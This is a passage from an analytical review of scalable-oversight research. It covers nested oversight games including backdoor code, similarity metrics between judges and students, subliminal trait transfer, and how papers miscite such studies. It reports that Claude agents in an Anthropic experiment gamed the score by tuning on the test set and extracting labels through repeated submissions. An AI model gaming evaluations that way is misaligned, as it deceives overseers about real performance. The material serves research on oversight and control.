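Two steps are best here, but the improvement is only 3 points. Nested oversight helps much more in games where a supervisor usually beats a student with the same general capability. In some simulations of such games, the best chain raised the success rate from about 5% to about 95%. If the supervisor's advantage is very large and both slopes are 1, the best step size approaches 174 points of arena Elo, so the best chain for a total gap of 1,500 has about nine steps.

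If two models of equal arena Elo are evenly matched in the game, splitting the gap into steps lowers the chance of success, because each student is stronger than its supervisor and every step succeeds less than half the time. With slopes of 1 and a total gap of 400, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps both succeed 6% of the time. Unequal slopes can have the same effect. In the invented case above, going from 800 to 1200 in two steps instead of one lowers the success rate from 24% to 18%.

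Nested oversight cannot help when the student's curve is exactly flat. The first student in the chain is then as hard to supervise as the last, so the first step succeeds as often as supervising the last student directly would, and further steps can only lower the overall success rate.

For each of the four games, the researchers took the best number of steps and estimated the chance that oversight succeeds across a total gap of 400 points of arena Elo:

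| Game | Estimated success rate at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The four percentages make debate look by far the safest, but they are not on a common scale. A debate judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time, while players that act at random almost never win the other three games.

The estimates generally fall as the final student gets stronger. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* reports that success drops to about zero beyond a gap of roughly 1,000, except in debate, where it settles near 50%.

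### How far the fitted lines reach

The strongest and weakest models in the study were 274 points apart, so no pair had a gap of 400. In a full grid of 14 models, only 8 of the 196 pairings have a student more than 200 points above its supervisor. Nested oversight uses narrower gaps at each step, but it still needs a final student 400 points above the first supervisor. Even if the first supervisor were the weakest model in the study, the final student would have to be 126 points above the strongest.

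Engels and colleagues report the four estimates without stating the first supervisor's arena Elo, which affects each estimate because the slopes are unequal. In backdoor code, for example, even at the widest gap in the study, between the weakest supervisors and the strongest students, supervisors won about half their games or more. For the same weak supervisor's success rate to fall to 10% at a gap of 400, the student's game rating would have to rise by about 380 points over the next 126 points of arena Elo, a slope of three. If the first supervisor were instead the strongest model, the final student would have an arena Elo of 1777, and a much gentler slope would produce the same 10%.

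The estimates also assume that the lines never level off, although the plateau model predicts that they eventually will. In backdoor code, a student whose programs always met the first two conditions could gain nothing more from them, so its curve might level off. The estimate for a very capable student would then be too pessimistic. If the supervisor's curve levelled off first, the estimate would be too optimistic.

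Small slopes are also hard to measure over a short range, but their effect grows with the range. A student slope of 0.3 changes the game rating by 82 points across the 274 points tested, which would lower a supervisor's success rate from 50% to 38%. Over 1,000 points, the same slope would lower it from 50% to 15%. A roughly flat curve, like the one for wargames, can therefore imply a steep loss of control at wide gaps. This may explain how the students' ratings could be mostly constant while the success rate fell toward zero.

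Each line pools six models from Google, five from Meta, and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. The four models with the highest arena Elo come from OpenAI and Google, while all the Llama models are at 1255 or below. Part of any slope could therefore be due to differences in the companies' training methods. The six Google models span 225 Elo points and the five Llama models span 152, which is enough to fit a rough line to each family and see whether the slopes agree.

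The horizontal axis, Arena Elo, partly measures which answers people like. The researchers suspect this explains some of the departures from the expected curve among weaker models in the counting game. A model that people rate highly for its friendly style would appear too far to the right, which could make a slope look shallower than it is.

The Elo ratings also limit what the grid can show, because the formula subtracts one rating from the other and so assumes that a better supervisor gains the same number of rating points against every student. If supervisors coped well up to a gap of 150 points and then failed abruptly, the fit would spread that failure across the ratings of the models involved. The plateaus could not represent an abrupt failure either, since each depends on one model's capability and not on the gap between two models. The paper plots the win rates for all pairs, so a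 reader could check whether the errors in the predictions grow with the gap.

The games tested each step of oversight separately, and no model that passed one step went on to supervise the next. Multiplying the success rates treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues warn that in practice errors could build up from one step to the next, or partly cancel. They also prompted models to behave adversarially. They would have preferred to train them to do so, but this was not possible for many of the proprietary models. They recommend repeating the analysis in more realistic settings such as RLHF.

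A limited search up to October 2026 found no replication or direct critique of the four-game grid, though some may exist. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir et al., 2025) makes a related criticism, arguing that experiments on debate do not generalize to other oversight protocols. It proposes scoring each protocol by how much it favours telling the truth over deceiving. The results from the four games support the concern about generalizing, since the slopes from debate would have been misleading about backdoor code.

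Most of the games took place between February and April 2025. Replaying them with newer models, some rated above 1377, would test the extrapolation directly, because the fitted lines already predict how such models should perform in both roles.

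## Changing the model family

A supervisor is least useful where it makes the same mistake as its student. In the judging setting, it accepts the student's wrong answer. In the labelling setting, it teaches the student an error that the student would have made anyway. Models from the same family may be especially likely to share mistakes, but OpenAI's grid used only one family and did not test this. Testing it requires a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap.

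### Error consistency

The simplest measure is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. This share is misleading on its own, because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. Error consistency, which researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

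Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 0.68. If the observed agreement is 0.84, error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50.

| Out of 100 questions | Independent mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 64 | 72 |
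| Only the first right | 16 | 8 |
| Only the second right | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Observed agreement | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.50 |

The first model is now the student, and the second is its judge. The questions have yes/no answers. The judge has no answer key and accepts an answer whenever it would have given the same one. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the judge accepts 4 of the student's 20 wrong answers and gives it a score of 68%. If their mistakes overlap, the judge accepts 12 and gives a score of 84%. The student's true accuracy is 80% in both cases, and the judge is equally capable in both.

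### CAPA

According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), error consistency has two weaknesses. It counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score of 1. It also ignores confidence, so a model that gives two options 49% and 51% counts as disagreeing with one that gives them 51% and 49%, although their predictions are nearly identical.

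Goel and colleagues therefore propose Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) for multiple-choice questions. It uses the same formula as error consistency but calculates both kinds of agreement differently:

- Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own stated probabilities, averaged over all questions.
- Chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × m, where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1 ÷ (number of wrong options). The factor m is there because two models that are both wrong will often choose different wrong answers.

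If the same two 80% models answer questions with four options, and each puts all its probability on one option, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3 = 0.653. CAPA is then 0.54 if the models choose the same wrong option on all 12 questions that both get wrong, 0.37 if they do so on 6 of the 12, and 0.19 if they never do. Error consistency is 0.50 in all three cases.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it also depends on how confident the models are. On yes/no questions, two fully confident models with 80% accuracy and 84% agreement have a CAPA of 0.50. If each model kept its answers but gave each one a probability of 75%, CAPA would be 0.09. A rise in CAPA can therefore mean that models share more mistakes or only that they have become more confident. Goel and colleagues checked their main findings with other measures, including error consistency, and found consistent trends.

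### Judges and the models that resemble them

Goel and colleagues had 9 judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

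Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The same pattern held outside the judges' own families. Across all pairs, the correlation between a judge's score for a model and the CAPA between judge and model averaged 0.84.

More accurate models deserve higher scores, and they also tend to resemble the judges more. After controlling for multiple-choice accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but was still statistically significant for all nine. Among models of equal accuracy, a CAPA 0.1 higher was associated with a score roughly 4 to 11 points higher. Shared mistakes should produce some of this association, since a judge without an answer key is unlikely to mark down an error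 it would make itself.

The Qwen example probably overstates the bias. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well on free-form answers compared with their multiple-choice scores, so Qwen2.5-7B may have earned part of its higher mark. Controlling for multiple-choice accuracy would not remove that part.

Replacing a judge with a model from another company does not guarantee an independent check, because the new judge could make many of the same mistakes. Measuring how much the two judges' mistakes overlap is a better guide to their independence than knowing who developed them.

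### Students and supervisors from different families

In the labelling setting, a student can learn from a supervisor of a different model family. EleutherAI tested Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B on 25 language datasets. On four, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model were all nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover. On each of the other 21, the student outperformed its supervisor. The metric was ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable with results based on accuracy.

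EleutherAI also tried to increase the gain and mostly failed. It had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but this did not consistently help, and neither did filtering the labels with probes. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the improvement was not significant in either of two statistical tests (p = 0.135 and 0.079). EleutherAI points out that its pair falls in the range of sizes where OpenAI's grid also showed little benefit from this loss, so a different family is not needed to explain the weak result.

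Goel and colleagues built on EleutherAI's code and trained twelve pairs. Four supervisors with roughly one to three billion parameters each labelled data for three students with seven to nine billion. With 15 tasks, this made 180 training runs, all using the confidence loss. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training on the supervisor's labels | 75.1% |
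| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Questions that either the supervisor or the ceiling model gets right | 89.2% |

The last row is higher than the ceiling because the supervisor has some knowledge that the student lacks, even after the student has trained on correct labels. Goel and colleagues call this complementary knowledge, and it is a reason to want a supervisor whose mistakes differ from the student's. On test questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the trained students were right 42% of the time. On questions that both got wrong, they were right about 12% of the time, which is probably noise, because retraining a model on a different half of the data flips about as many answers.

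The gain from training on weak labels was larger when the supervisor and the untrained student were less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. There are three reasons to be cautious about choosing a supervisor from another family on this basis, although the result seems to be strong evidence for doing so.

The accuracy gap between the two models explains much of the correlation between similarity and gain. An untrained student that does badly on a task often disagrees with its supervisor and also has a lot to gain. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in gain, compared with 72% before.

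The variation also comes mostly from the tasks, since all twelve pairs were about equally similar on any one task. The correlation is therefore much more useful for identifying which tasks benefit from weak supervision than for choosing a supervisor for a given task.

Goel and colleagues dropped three of their original supervisors (SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2-1B) because training under them made some students worse on tasks where the supervisor was less accurate than the untrained student. A human overseeing a superhuman system would also be less accurate than the untrained student, and the remaining results do not cover that case.

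Three of the supervisors have a larger model from the same family among the students, so the twelve pairs include something close to a family swap. The table gives the share of questions the trained student got right, among those its supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right.

| Student | Supervisor: Gemma 2 2B | Supervisor: Qwen2.5-1.5B | Supervisor: Llama 3.2-3B | Supervisor: Phi-2 |
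|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.0% (same family) | 69.4% | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0% | 73.3% (same family) | 77.2% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 72.3% | 72.1% | 73.4% (same family) | 69.0% |

Students rejected an average of 72.6% of their supervisor's mistakes when the supervisor came from their own family, and 71.7% when it came from another. The comparison is rough because the supervisors were not equally accurate. It also leaves out the number of mistakes that the two models share, which would reveal shared blind spots, because the table excludes questions that the ceiling model also gets wrong.

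Theory gives some support for mixing families. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied linear models on data with a misleading pattern, such as photographs in which cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. If exceptions to the pattern are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels, the student beats its supervisor given enough labels, and gains more when the two models represent the background differently. If exceptions are more common in one dataset than in the other, the student can fail to gain even with unlimited labels, so the benefit of using different models can disappear.

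### Mistakes grow more alike as capability rises

Choosing a supervisor from another family helps less if all families converge on the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues tested for this using the published answers of 130 models on MMLU-Pro and on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the models in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, the more capable models made more similar mistakes.

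If the trend continued, panels of judges would also become less useful. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time if their mistakes are identical.

Harder questions do not seem to explain the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest ones. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow users' requests, than among base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar datasets for this training. Confidence may also contribute, because it raises CAPA by itself, and they found that the instruction-tuned models were overconfident while the base models were well calibrated.

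A small comparison separates architecture from the other traits that a model family shares. Falcon3, a model family from the Technology Innovation Institute, includes an ordinary transformer and a version built on Mamba, a different architecture. All the models compared had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the Llama and Mistral models were within 5% of the Mamba model's accuracy.

| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-tuned models |
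|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer (same developer, different architecture) | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama or Mistral (different developer, same architecture) | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama or Mistral (both different) | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

Base models from the same developer were more similar than base models with the same architecture. After instruction tuning, however, the Falcon3 transformer was more similar to transformers from other developers than to the Mamba model from its own developer. The comparison covers very few models, but it suggests that a model's family is not fixed, because later training can make unrelated models more alike.

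Goel and colleagues warn that their three main results are all correlations. To show that similarity causes biased judging or smaller gains, researchers would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Their analyses date from early 2025, so they cannot show whether the trend has continued among the far more capable models released since.

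### Hidden traits and shared base models

A student can pick up more from a supervisor than its answers and mistakes. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait, such as a love of owls, generates data unrelated to the trait, such as sequences of numbers. The experimenters discard every output that contains anything except numbers. A student trained on the remaining sequences often starts to name owls as its favourite animal.

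Cloud and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded that number sequences pass on a trait only if the teacher and the student share a base model. Their theoretical explanation is that if two models start from the same parameters, training one on the other's outputs moves it in the direction the other has already moved, whatever the outputs are about.

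Later studies confirm that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger, but not that it is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the relationship between teacher and student one property at a time. Most of their models were 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia that differed in their random starting parameters, the order of their pretraining data, or both. For each kind of pair, they trained many students and compared them with control students whose teacher lacked the trait. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the typical increase among those students.

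| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo (different developer and architecture) | 14% | 2.5 points |

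All six results are far above chance, so traits can pass between unrelated models. But the typical increase was about 14 times larger within the same model than between Pythia and OLMo. Swapping teacher and student within a pair could also change the result a lot, because some models passed on a preference well but acquired one poorly. The models are tiny by current standards.

One explanation for the weaker transfer is that each model represents a trait partly in its own way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) extracted a direction for each of ten traits from the internal activations of two models. Pushing a model's activations in a trait's direction made it better at predicting text from a teacher with that trait. This worked most reliably when the direction and the text came from the same model.

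Traits pass between families more easily when the data are ordinary text. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a particular preference answers everyday requests, and the experimenters remove every answer that mentions the subject of that preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later investigations found subtle traces of the preference in such data, which people and language models can often spot. Some of the transfer between families may therefore work through the meaning of the text.

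The training method matters as much as the pair of models. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they adjusted all its parameters, and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the transfer to such adapters, but Tang and colleagues observed transfer without them, and Feng and colleagues found that training all the parameters can pass on the trait with far more data.

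In most weak-to-strong experiments the student is larger than its supervisor, so the two do not share a base model, and traits should pass only weakly between them through unrelated data. The effect would be strongest if a laboratory used one fine-tuned version of a model to label data for another version of the same model. An unwanted trait could then spread through labels that look harmless to a reader. Using a supervisor from another family would reduce this risk, at least for data whose content is unrelated to the trait.

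### A method that worked on Qwen models and not on Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents searched for better ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base on labels from the much weaker Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the technical details in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

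The 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method works in general. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and got back a PGR each time, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

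A better check was to apply the methods to tasks that the agents had not worked on. The researchers allowed themselves to adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical solutions and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the human baseline. The next best had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's own judgments before training, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics. All these tests used the same student and supervisor, so the results show how far the methods carry over to new data, but not to new models or model families.

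The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a different one, with a PGR of 0.78 on the Qwen pair. Nearly everything else had changed as well:

| | Qwen experiment | Sonnet 4 test |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen3-4B-Base, 4 billion parameters | Claude Sonnet 4, size unpublished |
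| Student's developer | Alibaba | Anthropic |
| Supervisor | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | Not named |
| Data | Public preference datasets | Helpfulness comparisons from production |
| Training system | Research code | Anthropic's production infrastructure |
| Search | 800 hours, many methods | One method, best of the settings tried |
| Measure | PGR | Points on a held-out evaluation |

The failure therefore cannot be due to Sonnet 4's size, capability or family. Wen and colleagues attribute it to a specific step in the method. The method starts by asking the untrained student which of two replies is better and recording how strongly it leans toward one of them. It then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, and combines the supervisor's label with the student's leaning to produce a corrected label. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the procedure repeats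 twice.

Suppose that the supervisor prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time. If the untrained student gives A a probability of only 10%, the corrected probability for A is 0.1 × 0.7 ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 21%, and the label flips to B. If the student gives A a probability of 45%, the corrected probability is 66%, close to the 70% from the supervisor alone. A student whose probabilities stay near 50% can therefore correct almost no labels.

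This happened with Sonnet 4, according to Wen and colleagues. On the production data, the model's leanings were too weak to change much. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they asked only for a one-letter choice between the two replies and did not let it reason first. They also note that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them, and that ideas found on small models may not work on large ones. Some approaches that failed on the Qwen models, such as those using reinforcement learning, might work on more capable models.

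Two further runs would narrow down the cause. Training Sonnet 4 on the public preference data would keep the new student and restore the old data, and training the Qwen pair on the production data would do the reverse. Testing the effect of model family would take a third run, with a student from another developer that matched Qwen3-4B-Base in capability.

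## When a result on one axis is cited for another

Most readers learn about a scaling check from one sentence in another paper. That sentence usually omits the study's design and uses a general word such as "gap" or "weak", so a result about one kind of change can be mistaken for evidence about another. The cases below come from papers and news coverage that were not systematically sampled, so they do not show how common the problem is. A citation is harmless if its claim holds whichever model changed, unsupported if the cited study did not test the claim, and wrong if the evidence contradicts it.

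### A gap that only one model widened

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study how a person should spend limited attention on overseeing an AI agent. At each step the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. In their review of earlier work, they cite Kenton and colleagues (2024) as finding that scalable oversight "breaks down when capability gaps become too large".

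The main experiments in that study changed only the judge. The closest result to a breakdown is that debate never helped Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. But when no information was hidden from the judge, debate also lowered the accuracy of the strongest judge, which had no capability gap with the debaters. If debate fails at both ends of the range, a wide gap cannot be the whole explanation.

Kenton and colleagues also varied the debaters and found that stronger debaters led to slightly better verdicts. They report the same with Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge, which was weaker than the best debaters. They call this some evidence that "judge accuracy increases as AI capabilities scale", which is nearly the opposite of what Overman and Bayati took from the study. Both conclusions can be true because Overman and Bayati's is about weaker judges and Kenton and colleagues' is about stronger debaters.

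The claim about gaps is therefore unsupported, though the study does support the narrower claim that debate did not help one very weak judge. Some of the loose wording comes from Kenton and colleagues, who describe changing the judge as a way to control the gap. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also cite the study for conditions in which weak models can judge strong ones "as well as where this breaks down". That wording is harmless because it does not name a cause.

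Liu and Alahi similarly write of their own data that "as the capability gap widens, the PGR decreases monotonically". This holds in their experiment, where AlexNet supervisors of varying quality trained a single DINO student. But they motivate their method with the "continual growth of large pre-trained models" and argue that human experts are "rather fixed", so the gap they describe would widen because the student improves, and their experiment did not vary the student.

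The claim is unsupported for a growing student, and it is wrong on OpenAI's language tasks, where PGR rose with student size. It may be right for images, since the stronger of the two DINO students in OpenAI's AlexNet experiment had the lower PGR.

Burns and colleagues, whose grid can separate the two kinds of change, also blur them. One of their captions reads "Student-supervisor agreement decreases with larger student-supervisor gaps", but the horizontal axis of the figure is student size. The distinction matters because the two ways of widening a gap affect agreement differently. If two models make independent mistakes on yes/no questions, and the student's accuracy is s and the supervisor's is w, their expected agreement is

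sw + (1 − s)(1 − w)

| Pair | Student's accuracy | Supervisor's accuracy | Gap | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pair | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 62% |
| Better student | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 66% |
| Worse supervisor | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 56% |

When the gap widens because the student is better, expected agreement rises, so a fall in agreement is surprising. When it widens because the supervisor is worse, a fall is expected. The numbers illustrate only the direction of these changes, because real models' mistakes are not independent. The caption doesn't mislead next to its figure, where the axis is labelled and the main text refers to larger students. Quoted alone, it would also apply to weaker supervisors, but a trend across student sizes is not evidence about them.

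The same paper also misuses "gap". It states that PGR on language tasks did not fall for larger gaps, which is true when a larger student widens the gap, but not when a smaller supervisor does.

Citations sometimes don't specify which model's capability changed. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a paper about monitoring language models for deception while they negotiate, cites a study by Yang and colleagues for an effect that "intensifies as the capability gap grows". A reader cannot tell whether one model got stronger or the other got weaker. The paper then suggests that the disparity itself creates conditions that encourage deception, but no set of model pairs can establish that without a further assumption.

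### Training results cited for judging

Elasky and colleagues test whether weak models can judge stronger ones. To support their design, they cite Burns and colleagues as establishing that the paradigm "underlying our judge setup is viable in principle". Burns and colleagues tested only students trained on weak labels, not judges.

Weak-to-strong generalization is a reason to think that a developer could tolerate some bad verdicts, but it is not evidence that weak judges give good ones. A supervisor that labels 70% of examples correctly can produce a student that scores 80%, because the student already knows part of the task from pretraining. When a judge rules correctly 70% of the time in an experiment without training, no later step improves its verdicts.

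The citation would be more relevant if the verdicts later served as rewards in training, as Elasky and colleagues intend. Even then, the closest of OpenAI's three tasks is reward modelling, where students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The citation therefore doesn't support the use of weak judges. This doesn't affect the paper's results, because Elasky and colleagues measure their judges directly.

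*Thinking Out Loud* uses the same study as a template for live monitoring, saying it "establishes the experimental paradigm we draw from". In that paradigm, a capability gap between two models stands in for the gap between people and a superhuman system. Borrowing this analogy is harmless because it doesn't rely on the study's results. *Thinking Out Loud* then asks whether stronger models are exploiting their weaker supervisors "beneath this promising generalization". OpenAI's experiments have little bearing on that question, because the student models learned to classify examples from labels and nothing in the setup gave them goals that conflicted with their supervisors'.

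Overman and Bayati write in *The Oversight Game* that weak-to-strong generalization "addresses whether weak oversight can control strong systems". This fairly describes the motive of Burns and colleagues, who introduce their work by asking how weak supervisors could control much smarter models. It would be unsupported as a description of their findings, because they measured accuracy on tests, and a model can be accurate without being under anyone's control.

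### Success rates without their scale

The four-game study by Engels and colleagues estimated that, when the student was 400 arena Elo points above the first supervisor, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. Three papers from 2026 cite the study, and each omits something that affects how a reader would understand it.

*Thinking Out Loud* states that "success rates fall below 52%" at this gap. That is true of all four estimates, but a reader would probably expect rates near 50%, and three of the four are below 14%.

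Elasky and colleagues accurately report that debate has the "highest nested-oversight success rate at a fixed Elo gap". However, the ranking does not show which protocols work better, because guessing alone would put debate far ahead of the other games. They add that the rates for all protocols decline as the overseen system grows stronger, though debate's rate had little room to fall.

Overman and Bayati (2026) describe their study as investigating success "as a function of the capability gap". This is a harmless description of its aim, but in the fitted results the gap alone was not enough to predict success.

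Model names can similarly obscure which scale is meant. Burns and colleagues used a "GPT-2-level" supervisor, and shortening this to "GPT-2 supervised GPT-4" names a model that was not in the experiment. That wording could also lead readers to confuse the experiment with the work of Jeon and colleagues, who did use GPT-2.

The same caution applies to the abstract's statement that GPT-4, trained with the confidence loss, came close to "GPT-3.5-level performance". The statement also does not cover all three tasks in the paper's summary figure, where the student is GPT-4 for language and chess but a 3.5-level model for reward modelling. The reward modelling result therefore differs from the other two in student as well as task.

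These labels do little harm when a reader only wants a rough sense of the gap, but they matter more to someone who wants to repeat the experiment or place it on a scale with newer models.

### Several changes reported as one

The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* ends with "and then the results vanished in production". The article covers the experiment in which AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a pair of Qwen models. According to the article, Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 and found no significant improvement.

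One part of The Decoder's account is wrong, because Wen and colleagues tried a different method, with a PGR of 0.78. The Decoder probably took the error from Anthropic's summary.

The null result is real, but it doesn't show that the method fails on larger models or on another company's models, because so much else changed along with the student. The word "vanished" also compares results in different units. The Qwen result is a share of a performance gap, while the Sonnet 4 result is half a point on a held-out evaluation. Converting one into the other requires the supervisor's score and the ceiling. "Production" is ambiguous too. It refers to Anthropic's training infrastructure and comparison data, but a reader might think a released product got worse.

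The body of the article is more careful than its headline. It mentions that the Qwen models are small and notes Anthropic's caveats, so a reader of the whole article can learn much of the design.

In a follow-up published later in 2026, Anthropic tested "whether a weaker Claude model could mitigate alignment failures in more powerful ones". Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix problems such as deception in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of the company's usual alignment training. After more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on safety benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. That solution used a training set of just over 2,000 examples, which Sonnet 5 built from simple templates and public datasets.

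The quoted phrase is a harmless description of the question, but the test has only one supervisor and one student, both from Anthropic. It would be a mistake to cite the result as weak-to-strong supervision in the sense of the earlier experiments, for three reasons:

- **The weaker model's job was different.** Sonnet 5 worked as a researcher, proposing training data and methods. The benchmarks did the scoring, so the experiment did not depend on Sonnet 5 recognizing good behaviour that was beyond its own ability.
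- **The gap is hard to place.** Anthropic calls Sonnet 5 weaker because it ranks below Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The student was an early checkpoint, and its index score may differ from that of the released model.
- **The measure is not PGR.** The share of the safety gap closed uses a perfect score as its upper end. PGR uses the strong ceiling, which is usually lower, so 65% on one measure does not correspond to 0.65 on the other.

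Anthropic also reports that its agents' methods remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked with. This result comes from separate experiments and is closer to a student sweep. A later paper could easily merge the two results into a claim that weaker models can align systems 4.7 times their size, which neither set of experiments tested.

### What a short citation can leave out

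Most of these sentences are defensible because they come from reviews of earlier work, where a citation mainly tells readers where to look. An author with one line per study has no room to describe a grid of results.

The citing papers' own results usually do not depend on the sentence either. Overman and Bayati, for example, tested an agent that had to cross a grid containing lava, which it had not encountered in training. The simulated human could recognize danger but did not know the way to the goal, and its only correction was a random safe move. The two still learned to reach the goal without a violation. This result does not depend on the paper's claim that oversight breaks down at large gaps. It even suggests that a much less capable overseer can be useful when its only job is to spot danger.

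A more accurate sentence doesn't have to be longer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) covers weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight in one sentence each. It describes the first as drawing useful behaviour out of a stronger model, and the second as the question of how a weak supervisor can give reliable feedback. Overman and Bayati's 2026 paper separates the two settings in three words, with weak evaluators that "judge or train" stronger models.

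The defence also fails when someone uses the sentence as a premise. The clearest example is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Elasky and colleagues describe one, sketched by Buhl and colleagues, in which training by debate helps to produce honest systems. It requires debate to supply a trustworthy reward signal, as well as assumptions about how training converges, how fully the models explore, and whether debaters can hide a flaw in an argument too complicated for the judge to follow.

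Elasky and colleagues state that they test only a narrower prerequisite, whether debate makes a weaker judge's verdicts more accurate on tasks with checkable answers. They also warn that, with their model pairs, they cannot cleanly separate the critic's lead over the judge from broader differences in capability. A safety case that cited only the paper's title, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, would omit both limits and the fact that debate did not help in two of the five pairs.

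Confusing the axes could change an argument's conclusion. Suppose a developer relies on human judges and reads that "debate works better as the gap narrows". If the study narrowed the gap by using better model judges, it estimated the benefit of an improvement the developer cannot make.

### Four facts that a citation should state

A citation of a scaling check should state four facts:

1. **Which model changed.** This can be the student, the supervisor or both. If the data, the training method or the measure also changed, the citation should mention that too.
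2. **Over what range.** The weakest and strongest models tested are usually enough. A range also shows when a claim goes beyond the data.
3. **In what unit.** Parameters, training compute, task accuracy and arena Elo can give different gaps for the same pair.
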